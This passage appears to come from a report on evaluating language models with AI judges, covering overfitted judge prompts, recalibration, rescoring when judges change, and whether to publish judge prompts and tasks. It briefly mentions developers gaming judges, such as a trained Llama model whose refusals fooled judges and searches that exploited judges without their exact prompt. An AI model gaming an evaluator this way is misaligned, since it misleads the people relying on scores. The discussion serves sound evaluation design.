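In one kind of stream, an optimiser that rewrote only the rubric had a median error of 0.37 points just before the change, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the change, its error was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original prompt. By the end, after two more scheduled revisions, its error was 0.52, again well below that of the original prompt. Across all streams, most set-ups recovered only part of their earlier advantage.

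These figures are better evidence of overfitting than of drift in an unchanged judge. After the change, the original prompt's error seems to have fallen from roughly 0.85 to 0.6, while the tuned prompt's seems to have risen. The tuned prompt had probably overfitted to the earlier mix of scores, although Kleinkop and colleagues note that they didn't establish the cause. Revising the prompt whenever recent errors were high worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule, with overall errors of 0.47 and 0.53 respectively. But every turn in the experiment came with an immediate and reliable human rating, which real deployments rarely have.

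Regular recalibration makes sense for monitoring a chatbot, but a leaderboard needs a fixed judge model, prompt and settings to keep its scores comparable over time. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it, so fixing the version isn't always possible. Regularly rerunning the judge on a stored set of human-labelled answers would reveal such a change.

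When a benchmark's developers have to switch judges, they can have the new judge rescore the old models' stored answers. Suppose the old judge gave model A 60 points and the new judge gives model B 66. If the new judge gives A's stored answers 64, B's lead is two points rather than six. Rescoring matters most for pointwise benchmarks, because Zheng and colleagues expected their grades to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

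Switching judges doesn't require new human labels, because the new judge can grade the answers that people have already labeled. Evaluating a new model does require new labels, which can be hard to get. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by human experts, notes that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are no longer available, and that other experts would give different numbers. If the new experts also rated some of the old answers, evaluators could estimate that difference.

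Developers also have more time to optimise against a judge that never changes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same judge for a set period, then replace it and rescore all the stored answers with the new one.

### Publishing judge prompts and test items

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and judge prompt lets outsiders check them but also lets developers tune to them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model task selection as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer has no reason to improve at anything beyond the published tasks if the evaluator uses a fixed set, but when tasks are drawn at random from a hidden set, the developer's best strategy is to improve at everything that might appear.

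This protection weakens as each round reveals more tasks. In their model, the loss from the developer's specialisation is at most

$$4B\,\frac{m}{m+N}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks revealed so far, $N$ is the number of possible tasks and $B$ is the largest difference in score that any task can produce between two models. Since the loss can't exceed $B$ anyway, the bound is informative only while $m$ is less than a third of $N$. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, that is 16 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, because fresh examples of the same kinds still teach the developer what the test covers.

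Their model treats scores as correct measures of performance, so it leaves out the judge's errors. Keeping tasks private offers little protection against these errors, since tricks such as the trained Llama model's refusals can also work on new prompts.

Hiding the judge prompt offers limited protection, because BITE and the null-model search both worked without its exact wording. Limiting how many scores a developer can get before publishing a result would hinder both kinds of search more directly. Hiding the prompt also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws in the judge's instructions. If Artificial Analysis had not published the instructions for AA-Briefcase, outsiders could not see that the benchmark might pass an invented citation.

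Evaluators have a stronger reason to publish judge prompts and model versions than to publish tasks still in use. They can keep current tasks private, give independent auditors access to them, and publish them once they are retired. If they also published every answer and the judge's verdict on each, outsiders could label a random sample themselves and check the corrected scores.
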